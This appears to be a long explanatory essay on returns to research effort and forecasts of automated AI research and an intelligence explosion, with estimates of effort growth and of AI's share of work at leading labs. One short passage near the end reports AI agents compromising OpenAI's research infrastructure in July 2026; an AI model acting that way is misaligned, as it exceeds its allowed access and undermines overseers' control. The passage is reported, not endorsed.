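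The figure of 5 for chips is imprecise. If the newest recruits were less able than existing researchers, useful work grew more slowly than spending, so true effort rose less than 18-fold and $r$ is higher. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that Bloom and colleagues' measure covers equipment as well as labour. If labour had grown without new equipment, each doubling of it would have produced less progress, so 5 overstates what extra researchers could do by themselves.

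When growth is steady, we can estimate only $r$, the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$. An $r$ of 5 could mean that $\lambda$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, or that $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1. Other research surveyed by Erdil and colleagues suggests that crowding is fairly severe in general, which would favour the smaller pair.

They also report a more basic problem, which is that often no available measure of effort predicts progress better than a model in which effort has no influence ($\lambda = 0$). The values of $r$ therefore depend heavily on assuming that the law of motion is right. This result isn't good evidence that effort is useless, since effort that grows smoothly is hard to tell apart from the passage of time. The same difficulty arises when comparing Wright's law with Moore's law.

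### What happens if effort stops growing?

With effort constant, nothing offsets the growing difficulty, and the growth rate falls in proportion to $\beta g_A$. That gives

$$\frac{dg_A}{dt} = -\beta g_A^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g_A(t) = \frac{g_0}{1+\beta g_0 t}$$

where $g_0$ is the growth rate at the moment effort stops growing. Progress doesn't stop, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of growth "fizzling out".

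Chan and colleagues cite recent estimates that better software alone halves the compute needed to train an AI system of a given ability about every 4.5 months. In their model, $\beta$ for AI is close to 1. If all the effort behind that progress stopped growing today, the slowdown would look like this:

| Time since effort stopped growing | Doubling time at the current growth rate | Efficiency gained so far | Gain if growth had not slowed |
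|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 months | 1× | 1× |
| 1 year | 13 months | 2.8× | 6.3× |
| 2 years | 21 months | 4.7× | 40× |
| 5 years | 46 months | 10× | about 10,000× |

The doubling that begins after one year would take about 18 months rather than 13, because growth keeps slowing during that time. A forecaster who extended the 4.5-month trend for five years would overestimate the gain a thousandfold.

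Growth in chip density would have slowed much more gently. If the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, then with $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, density would still have grown about a thousandfold by 2014, instead of three-millionfold. Chips in 2014 would have been about as dense as real chips were in 1991.

The difference arises because $\beta g_0$ equals $\lambda g_E$ in a field that has been growing steadily. How quickly progress slows after a freeze in effort therefore depends on how fast effort was growing before the freeze. If effort was growing at 6.7% a year and $\lambda$ equals 1, progress takes 15 years to fall to half its original pace. In the AI example it takes six and a half months. Progress that depends on rapidly growing effort slows most sharply when that growth ends, even if the field's $r$ is high.

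By the same equation, rising difficulty slows a field only when research effort fails to keep up with it, and extra effort can make a milestone arrive earlier. Suppose the chip industry had doubled its research effort overnight and then resumed its usual 6.7% growth. Progress would have sped up at first and later returned to its old rate, leaving the field about ten years ahead of its original path, because effort normally took that long to double. If effort had instead begun growing twice as fast, density growth would have climbed towards 70% a year.

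### Do diminishing returns rule out an intelligence explosion?

Thorstad argues that diminishing returns to research make an intelligence explosion very unlikely. In such an explosion, AI systems would improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they were far more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked. People first catch the easily fooled fish near the surface, and then each catch takes longer because the remaining fish are deeper and warier.

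He gives several examples besides chips. Each inflation-adjusted billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while the growth of crop yields fell by 15%. The law of motion is consistent with this, because a 60% rise over twenty years is only about 2.4% a year. That is roughly half of what appears necessary, based on the American figures, to keep yields growing at a steady rate.

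Human research slows down partly because researchers must master a growing body of knowledge, and Thorstad allows that AI researchers might be better at this than people. But he holds that fishing-out is a feature of the problems themselves, so replacing the researchers can't remove it. The algebra largely supports him, because the exponent $\beta$ belongs to the technology and would be the same for better researchers.

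He then argues that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement. Whether this is so depends on $\beta$. If the technology improves by a factor of $M$, the effort needed to sustain the same growth rate rises by a factor of $M^{\beta/\lambda}$, or $M^{1/r}$. "Small but compounding" describes the decline for chips, where $M$ was about three million and the effort rose by a factor of only 18. It badly understates the decline for crops, where $r$ is 0.3. At that value, sustaining growth takes ten times as much effort after output doubles, and would take about ten billion times as much after a thousandfold improvement.

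So the outcome depends on whether research effort grows fast enough to overcome diminishing returns, and in an intelligence explosion the AI systems would add to that effort themselves. If AI supplied all of it, the dividing line would be an $r$ of 1, under assumptions that need their own discussion. Thorstad calls the chip industry a prime example of declining research productivity, but its $r$ is far higher than that of crops, so crop yields would support his conclusion better. This comparison doesn't address his other objection, that intelligence may not rise in proportion to computing power.

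### Does science advance in a straight line?

The AI researcher François Chollet took a stronger position in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He argued that science advances only linearly, although the resources going into it grow exponentially. By his figures, the number of scientists grew about tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century, yet he thought physics had advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940, and perhaps slightly less. He also wrote that computers had become about a million times faster since 1960, while the stock of algorithms was only a few times better.

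To explain this, Chollet simulated a field containing 100 possible discoveries. Each had a random impact and required a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrived one at a time, each with 100 points of effort, and chose the remaining discoveries that would give them the greatest total impact. On average, the first researcher contributed 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that impact per researcher falls exponentially, so exponential growth in the number of researchers produces only linear progress.

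His numbers fit a square root much better than an exponential decline. If researchers always take the discoveries with the most impact per point of effort, the total impact in such a field grows as the square root of the total effort. This predicts contributions of 816, 338 and 259 points from the three researchers, close to what he found. An exponential decline would mean the same percentage drop each time, but the contribution fell by 61% from the first researcher to the second and by only 21% from the second to the third.

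A square root corresponds to $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, so $r$ is one half. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, total impact also grows exponentially, at half the rate. Progress in a field that behaved like Chollet's simulation would therefore accelerate for as long as the square-root relationship held.

The square-root relationship can't hold forever, because the discoveries run out. It would take about 50 researchers to make all 100 of them, and the square root stops applying after roughly the first 17, when two-thirds of the impact has been used up. From then on returns fall faster, and eventually more effort achieves nothing. Chollet's argument is much stronger here. He answers the objection that new fields keep opening up by treating them as discoveries from another finite pool, so that they too yield less and less. This seems reasonable as a claim about the very long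 run, but it doesn't establish how large the pool is, and he had no data to estimate that.

Chollet used the exponential decline again to model a self-improving AI. Each discovery helps the AI find the next one faster, but the impact of successive discoveries shrinks exponentially, so its total knowledge approaches a ceiling and its progress slows toward zero unless its computing resources grow exponentially. This stagnation follows directly from the exponential decline he assumed. Under the square root that his simulation actually produced, an AI whose research effort grew in proportion to its knowledge would advance at a steady pace until the pool ran low. His model therefore still supports his conclusion that there would be no explosion.

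### Absolute or proportional gains?

His observation that physics has made linear progress from exponentially growing effort is an impression, not a measurement. If it is right, physics may still have the same record as chips, measured in different units. Counted in doublings of transistor density, chips have also advanced linearly, at one doubling every two years, while effort grew exponentially.

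The choice of unit mattered in Thorstad's dispute with Bostrom, and it also determines whether chip research got harder. The effort per added transistor fell, while the effort per doubling of the transistor count rose. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on Bloom and colleagues' findings, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find in proportional terms but asks why proportional growth should be the benchmark.

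Erdil and colleagues' rule for choosing the unit is that the law of motion is appropriate when exponentially growing effort eventually produces exponentially growing output. If a measure $X$ rises linearly instead, $\exp(X)$ is the better choice for $A$. For example, if each doubling of computing power adds the same number of points to a chess program's Elo rating, which measures how well it plays, then a steady rise in rating is equivalent to steady percentage growth in efficiency. A forecaster should fit the law to efficiency, then convert the result back to Elo.

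Converting correctly between units doesn't change the projected date. A chip with a given number of transistors arrives in the same year whether the forecaster counts transistors or doublings. The choice of unit changes the date only if it leads the forecaster to extend the wrong curve or misplace the target. For example, a forecaster who has only seen linear gains in Elo might assume that they will continue after effort levels off, when the law of motion implies that they would slow down.

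Knowing that growth is exponential doesn't settle the timing either. Thorstad points out that exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, since each year adds more than the last, but is steady in relative terms. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold if it grew at 2% a year, but only 20 years if it doubled every two years.

For AI, the conversion is the hard part because there is no agreed scale for intelligence, although engineers can measure how much less computing power a task takes than it used to. Ord notes that many recent models are built to avoid this problem by using $A$ for efficiency, so an increase in $A$ means more AI workers, not more intelligent ones. Chan and colleagues would like $A$ to include both efficiency and intelligence, but find it unclear how much of one should count as equal to a given amount of the other.

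This uncertainty affects $r$. Measuring chips by the width of their features instead of the number of transistors in a given area lowers $r$ from about 5 to about 2.5, because halving the width quadruples the density, so the same history contains half as many doublings. Both figures are valid, but comparing $r$ with 1, as models of self-improving AI do, makes sense only if doubling the measured output doubles the research effort it supplies. Inference efficiency comes closest to this, since halving the computing power an AI system needs allows the same chips to run twice as many AI researchers.

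## How much effort goes into AI research, and how fast is it growing?

Calculating the returns to AI research requires knowing how fast research effort has grown. The available figures range from 11% a year to more than threefold a year, mainly because they are based on different measures of effort. The choice of measure matters because the less effort appears to have grown, the more progress each unit of it seems to have produced.

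### What can a forecaster count?

Counting AI researchers by their published papers requires deciding which papers belong to the field. Chan and colleagues point out that a narrow definition leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also drives progress, while a broad one includes too many people. Either error distorts the growth rate unless the number of people counted grows as fast as the number whose work drives progress. Author counts also miss research that companies don't publish, and they give a student with a laptop the same weight as an engineer with ten thousand chips. Davidson's figure of 11% annual growth in the number of AI researchers dates from 2021, before the chatbot boom.

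Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown much faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. These totals include people who sell and support products, so the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate. They also overstate growth in the field as a whole, because a researcher who moves from a university to OpenAI increases the company's staff without increasing the total number of researchers.

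Neither count includes computing power. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and 10% for the final training of models it released. Nobody has published a time series of the computing power used for experiments alone, so Cunningham and colleagues substitute the world's stock of AI chips, which grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. The stock is a good substitute only if companies keep dividing their chips between research and customers in the same proportions.

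Total research spending would cover both staff and computing, but there is no data series for that either. Even if there were, a forecaster would have to adjust it for prices. When spending triples, effort grows 3.75-fold if staff and computing become 20% cheaper on average, but only 2.5-fold if pay rises make them 20% more expensive. No standard price index fits AI research, because computing prices fall quickly and wages don't.

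The newest form of research effort is the computing power used to run AI systems as researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents (AI systems that write and run code by themselves) had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth is hard to interpret without knowing the share itself, which could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

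| Measure | Latest growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, whole field | 11% a year (2021 figure) | 6.6 years |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2- to 3-fold a year (2023 to 2025) | 8 to 12 months |
| AI chips worldwide, as a stand-in for experiment compute | 3.3-fold a year | 7 months |
| Total research spending | no series | unknown |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute running coding agents | 100-fold in six months (to July 2026) | about 4 weeks |

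### Combining the inputs

The spending-weighted index from Cunningham and colleagues combines these inputs as follows:

$$g_E = S_Lg_L + S_Xg_X + S_Kg_K$$

Here $g_E$ is the growth rate of research effort. The other terms are the spending shares ($S$) and continuous growth rates ($g$) of staff ($L$), experiment compute ($X$) and the computing power that runs AI researchers ($K$).

Spending shares make sense as weights if companies spend their money well. Suppose experiments take 60% of a research budget. Buying 1% more of them costs 0.6% of the budget, and it raises total effort by 0.6% if a dollar spent on experiments buys as much research as a dollar spent on anything else. If a dollar bought more research elsewhere, a sensible company would already have moved it. The argument is weaker when a company can't buy all the chips it wants at the going price. An extra chip is then worth more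 to the company than its price, so the index gives computing power too little weight.

For example, suppose a company spends 30% of its research budget on staff, 60% on experiments and 10% on running AI researchers. The 30% is close to an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Suppose also that staff and experiment compute grow at roughly the rates above, and that the growth for AI researchers is tenfold, a figure chosen only for illustration.

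| Input | Share of spending | Growth in a year | Continuous growth rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 30% | 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Experiment compute | 60% | 3.3-fold | 1.19 | 0.72 |
| Compute for AI researchers | 10% | 10-fold | 2.30 | 0.23 |
| All research effort | 100% | 3.4-fold | 1.22 | 1.22 |

Effort grows by a factor of $e^{1.22}$, or 3.4, a year. Swapping the shares of staff and experiments only lowers this to 3.1, because the two grow at similar rates. The share for AI researchers matters more. If it were 30%, with 25% for staff and 45% for experiments, effort would grow 4.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues didn't know the shares and assumed threefold growth, which is about the growth from staff and experiments alone. They expect the current figure to be higher because of coding agents.

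The size of the difference depends on when the forecaster measures the shares. Suppose coding agents went from 0.1% of OpenAI's research spending to 10% in six months, while its total research compute grew 1.8-fold (the rate for chips worldwide). Weighting the agents by their starting share implies that they added about 0.5% to research effort, while using their final share implies nearly 70%. Updating the weight continuously gives about 12%, which is probably the fairest figure. So a hundredfold increase in one input may have had only a modest effect on the total.

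The index also leaves out improvements in the AI models that do research, because it counts the chips they run on. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability separately with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models' results on many benchmarks onto one scale. By the estimates they cite, one extra point is worth about as much as running 16 to 35% more AI workers. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that rate, the same computing power supplies between 11 and 120 times as much AI labour with Opus 4.8 as with 3.7 Sonnet. The rate is uncertain because it combines two studies of different tasks and older models. But if it's even roughly right, counting chips greatly understates how fast AI labour is growing.

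### How much of the work does AI do?

The best figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which each measured their own work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company approved and added to its shared codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits at the start of 2025.

Anthropic has also estimated the share of its research and development that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. AI was therefore writing most of the company's code well before it could do a third of its research and development without close supervision.

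OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, though researchers had more computing power as well.

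An agent-workday can be worth more or less than a human one, so AI doesn't necessarily supply three-quarters of OpenAI's research effort. An agent might finish in an hour what would take a person all day, or it might spend all night on a dead end. If an agent-workday is worth a tenth of a human one, agents add 31% to the effort of the human staff. If it is worth two human workdays, total effort is about seven times what people supply alone. The sevenfold figure is hard to believe given OpenAI's other results. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what agents produced, and on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes.

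### Why isn't a share of code a share of effort?

Researchers also choose questions, design experiments and interpret results. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, and AI takes over 80% of it without supervision. A project would then take 60% as long, so the researcher could do about 1.7 times as much work. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, output would only double. In practice, people also have to check the code, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

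AI also makes code so easy to produce that people write more of it for less important purposes. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. In a separate survey, Anthropic found that 27% of the work its staff did with Claude's help was work they wouldn't have done otherwise, such as building nice-to-have tools.

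Some of this extra work is valuable. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic would probably never have given anyone that job, so it would be wrong to count the fixes as four years of research effort. They were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's salary.

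The same problem affects Anthropic's figure that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that if coding used to take half of people's time, and each line of code still needs as much other work as before, then faster coding alone can at most double the amount of code. So either AI has sped up the other work too, or people now write much more code for each unit of research, and probably both are true to some extent.

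The 80% figure may understate Claude's share of merged code. If engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times what they merged in 2024. It seems unlikely that people are typing more code than before. Anthropic says that its tracking misses some of Claude's work, and that the remainder includes code that other software generates automatically.

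Survey estimates of how much AI increases workers' output vary widely. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found 1.4 to 2 times.

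METR has also tried to measure how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research as a whole. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

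Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. The disagreement with METR is about computing power used for research, not for training finished models. If AI helped researchers produce ideas faster, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them, and that computing power would account for part of the progress. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for only 55% of the increase. This objection seems right in principle, but how much it lowers METR's figure depends on how fast Anthropic's research compute grew.

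### Is AI research effort growing 25-fold a year?

A much larger growth rate comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They estimate that the research effort AI systems could supply grows at least 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human researchers across all fields. The figure is the product of two trends:

- The computing power available for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year.
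- The amount of work that AI systems of a given ability can do with that computing power grows about tenfold a year.

The tenfold figure comes mainly from prices. In late 2022, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). By early 2025, a better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop in less than three years. MacAskill and Moorhouse regard 25-fold as conservative, because developers can also use their gains to make AI researchers more able instead of more numerous. Including improvements that developers make after the main training would raise the 25-fold estimate to 75-fold.

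Using prices probably counts some progress twice. Chan and colleagues note that part of the fall in prices came from cheaper hardware. Cheaper hardware lets companies buy more computing power, which the 2.5-fold figure already includes, but it doesn't let a given amount of computing power do more work. If cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 1.4 in the yearly price drop, growth is about 18-fold a year instead of 25-fold.

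The price drop also applies only to a fixed level of ability. A company that always uses the newest model gets more capable AI workers each year, but their number may grow far more slowly than 25-fold. Whether this makes the estimate too high or too low depends on how much more research a better model does.

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the 25-fold rate to the period after AI systems collectively match human researchers. Until then, total research effort grows more slowly. If AI supplies 0.1% of all research effort and grows 25-fold in a year, the total grows by only about 6%. If AI supplies 1%, the total grows by 28%, and if it supplies half, 13-fold. A forecaster who applied the 25-fold rate to all research today would therefore predict takeoff much too early, but extending the total's slow growth would miss a sudden change. At 25-fold a year, AI's contribution could go from 0.1% of human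 effort to equal it in a little over two years.

They also describe AI effort as growing about 600 times faster than human effort, which compares a rise of 2,400% a year with one of 4%. The ratio is only about 80 if we compare doubling times instead. AI effort, growing 25-fold a year, doubles every two and a half months, while human effort, growing 4% a year, doubles every 18 years.

None of these objections brings the estimate close to 4%. Even in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, where training compute stops growing and AI doesn't speed up its own development, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade after it matches human effort. The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that AI will soon be able to do nearly all the thinking that research requires.

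### Could one company run millions of AI researchers?

Chan and colleagues estimate how many researchers one company's computers could replace if AI systems were as good as human experts. OpenAI alone can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's workday. Dividing one by the other gives

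$$\frac{10^{13}\text{ tokens a day}}{5\times10^5\text{ tokens per workday}} = 2\times10^7$$

or 20 million researchers. The number of tokens per workday could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so their range is 2 million to 200 million.

The actual workforce is far smaller than this potential one. At the rate OpenAI measured in mid-August, a company with 3,000 researchers would run the equivalent of about 9,300 agents working full days. The estimate of the potential workforce assumes that all of the company's computing power for running models goes to research, but most of it presumably serves customers now. If a tenth went to research, the range would fall to between 200,000 and 20 million.

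It also assumes that expert-level AI systems will need no more computing power to run than today's systems. Current systems don't seem to be at expert level. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, according to *Our latest work*, its list of recent publications. If the first systems to meet such a standard need a hundred times as much computing power per workday, the middle estimate falls from 20 million to 200,000.

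Research would speed up by less than the increase in the number of AI researchers. If its speed grows with the square root of the number of researchers, as in the ditch example, going from 3,000 researchers to 2 million makes progress about 26 times as fast, and going to 200 million makes it about 260 times as fast. Both figures assume enough computing power is left for all their experiments.

### What could slow the growth of effort?

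Effort could grow much more slowly than it does now even if none of the inputs shrank. In the index example, if staff grew by 20% a year, experiment compute by 50% and compute for AI researchers threefold, total effort would grow 1.5-fold a year instead of 3.4-fold. It would then double every 20 months instead of every 7.

Skilled people may be the first resource to run short. If a company with 3,000 researchers tripled that number every year, it would need all of the world's roughly ten million researchers in seven to eight years, and it would run out of AI specialists much sooner. AI systems can take over some of the work, but as long as people must steer agents and review their code, a shortage of people also limits how much useful work the agents can do.

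In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Companies use the same chips to run experiments, run AI systems that do research, and serve paying customers, so they can expand one use faster than their total supply grows only by holding back another. Research effort could therefore grow faster than the stock of chips for a while if companies prioritize it, or more slowly if customers pay enough.

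Power is likely to become a constraint later. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before reaching limits on power and other inputs. At the recent growth rate they give, 4.5-fold a year, that would take about six years. Local opposition to data centres could bring the limit forward. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

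So far, capital has kept up with the growth in research effort. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. That is faster than effort grows in the index example. But Cunningham and colleagues note that most of these companies' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue, so funding could fall quickly if investors lost confidence. Even if investors stay confident, spending that began at 1% of a country's income and tripled every year would exceed that income in just over four years.

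Safety measures can also reduce research effort, at least temporarily. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and computing power for such training fell sharply. In August, it restricted work on one model, Astra, because of evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Computing power for models of that class fell by 59% the following week, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

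## How much AI progress has each unit of effort bought?

Research effort at the leading AI companies has grown roughly threefold a year. To estimate how much progress that effort produced, a forecaster also needs a growth rate for output. Most studies use algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers reach the same performance with less compute. If this year's methods need a sixth of the compute that last year's did, efficiency has risen sixfold.

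In an early measurement of this kind, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) compared how much compute programs needed to reach the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019, programs needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, which Hernandez and Brown describe as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Moore's law would have given only an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

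This method needs a single test that stays useful for years. Most tests soon become too easy for language models, and older models would have scored near zero on a test that challenges the newest ones.

### How do researchers estimate efficiency?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around the problem by putting many tests on one scale. They assumed that each model has a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$, related by

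$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha(C - D)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. We can compare the values of $C$ for two models that took different tests, because other models took both tests. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

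They then separated the effect of compute from the effect of better algorithms:

$$C = k\ln F + b$$

$F$ is the compute used to train the model, $k$ is how much capability extra compute adds, and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms. To find $k$, they compared models of different sizes within a family, which share the same algorithms and data. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average $k$ of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. Matching a year's gain with compute alone would have required $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six, times as much compute, so better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. Chan and colleagues take their doubling time of roughly 4.5 months from this estimate.

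The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to 50-fold a year. Most of the uncertainty comes from $k$. The two older Llama families imply gains of four- to fivefold a year. Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold because its $k$ is lower, meaning that extra compute adds less capability, so the method credits algorithms with more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the low value and trust it less than the others. Without Llama 3.1, the estimates imply that efficiency doubles every five to six months.

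$F$ also leaves out some compute. Reasoning models score higher partly because they use more compute for each answer, so the method may count some of that extra compute as better algorithms.

### Why have prices fallen faster?

The price of running a model of fixed ability has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. If efficiency gains explained the whole drop, efficiency would be doubling every one to four months, but prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. Developers can also trade one kind of compute for another, using 10 to 100 times as much in training to get a model that needs a tenth as much to run.

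*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an attempt to remove the effect of cheaper hardware. It covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on a test of graduate-level science questions. The remaining improvement was about 3.2-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months. This is close to an older Epoch AI estimate for training, which was a doubling every 8.4 months across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. So the largest price falls are probably a poor measure of algorithmic progress, though the corrected figure comes from only a few models over about a year and a half.

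Most published estimates of $r$ use training efficiency because it has the longer record. But the number of AI researchers a company's chips can support depends on how efficiently trained models run. Nobody knows how similar the returns are under the two measures.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Even a perfect record of efficiency wouldn't show how much of the gain researchers would have achieved without bigger computers. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*. According to Tadepalli's summary, they retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the differences to the largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining gain, which developers would have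 had at any scale, was only 2.6-fold, or one doubling every eight years.

The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is one such change. It saves a lot of compute in large training runs and relatively little in small ones.

Suppose an old method needs $F$ units of compute to reach some level of performance and a new one needs only $F^{0.8}$. At a level where the old method needs 100,000 units, the new one needs 10,000, a tenth as many, and at a higher level where the old method needs 10 billion, the new one needs 100 million, a hundredth as many. If developers moved from the first level to the second, measured efficiency would rise another tenfold without any new discovery.

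Efficiency gains of this kind would slow if training runs stopped growing, and speed up if they grew faster, even with the same number of researchers. However, the 2.6-fold figure doesn't include everything research achieved, since researchers also had to invent the transformer, and a company that already has large computers keeps the transformer's benefits. We can't learn from the historical record how quickly researchers would find further improvements if training runs stayed at their current scale.

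### What do the estimates of r say?

Erdil and colleagues made the first careful estimates of $r$ (doublings of output per doubling of effort) for software. Their best data came from Stockfish, a chess program with detailed records of effort and output from 2013 to 2024.

They measured output by converting Stockfish's Elo rating into efficiency. Doubling the computer's speed adds about 99 points, so they counted each gain of that size as one doubling of efficiency. They measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out changes to the program. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an $r$ of 2.4. But when they fitted the full law of motion to the data, $r$ was only 0.83, with $\lambda$ at 0.39 and $\beta$ at 0.48.

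The simple ratio is nearly three times too high because growth wasn't steady. With an $r$ of 0.83, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19%, so in the fitted model the 55% pace was temporary. Part of that growth came from a sudden jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

Chess provides some evidence that effort matters, since the model predicted later progress slightly better when it included effort. This result could be misleading if developers ran more tests whenever the program was already improving quickly. Tests also use computing power, so the return of 0.83 reflects computing power as well as people's work.

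Erdil and colleagues had much less data for other fields. They combined a single average rate of progress with the number of authors publishing in the field, and got an $r$ of about 1.4 for computer vision and 1.6 for reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, they measured output by the reduction in training data needed, not in compute. Their estimates for two older kinds of software, for solving logic problems and for linear programming, were 3.5 and 1.1.

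Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson combined these results with other evidence in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They noted that the typical algorithm across computer science had become about 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees had grown by about 7% a year, which suggests an $r$ of 4. They guessed that $r$ for AI software was between 1 and 4 after allowing for improvements that the efficiency figures miss. They then used their judgement to lower this range to between 0.5 and 2 for a future in which compute stops growing.

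Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, applied Erdil and colleagues' method to three fields, including language models. They again measured output as an average rate of efficiency growth. They measured effort as the number of papers in the field, although Chan and colleagues describe it as the number of authors. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of $r$ ranged from 1.2 to 1.9.

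| Estimate | Output | Effort | Central $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | efficiency, from Elo ratings | tests per day | 0.83 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Erdil and colleagues, computer vision | training efficiency | authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Forethought, AI software | efficiency, with allowances for other gains | researchers | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | training efficiency | papers | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
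| Ho and Whitfill, reinforcement learning | efficiency | papers | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.4 to 2.7 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | training efficiency | papers | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |

The chess range is a 95% interval, Forethought's is a best guess, and the others are 90% intervals. Only the language-model interval lies entirely above 1. The six results are not all independent, because the computer-vision estimates share a method and much of their data, and Forethought's range draws on Erdil and colleagues' work.

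### What happens when compute counts as effort?

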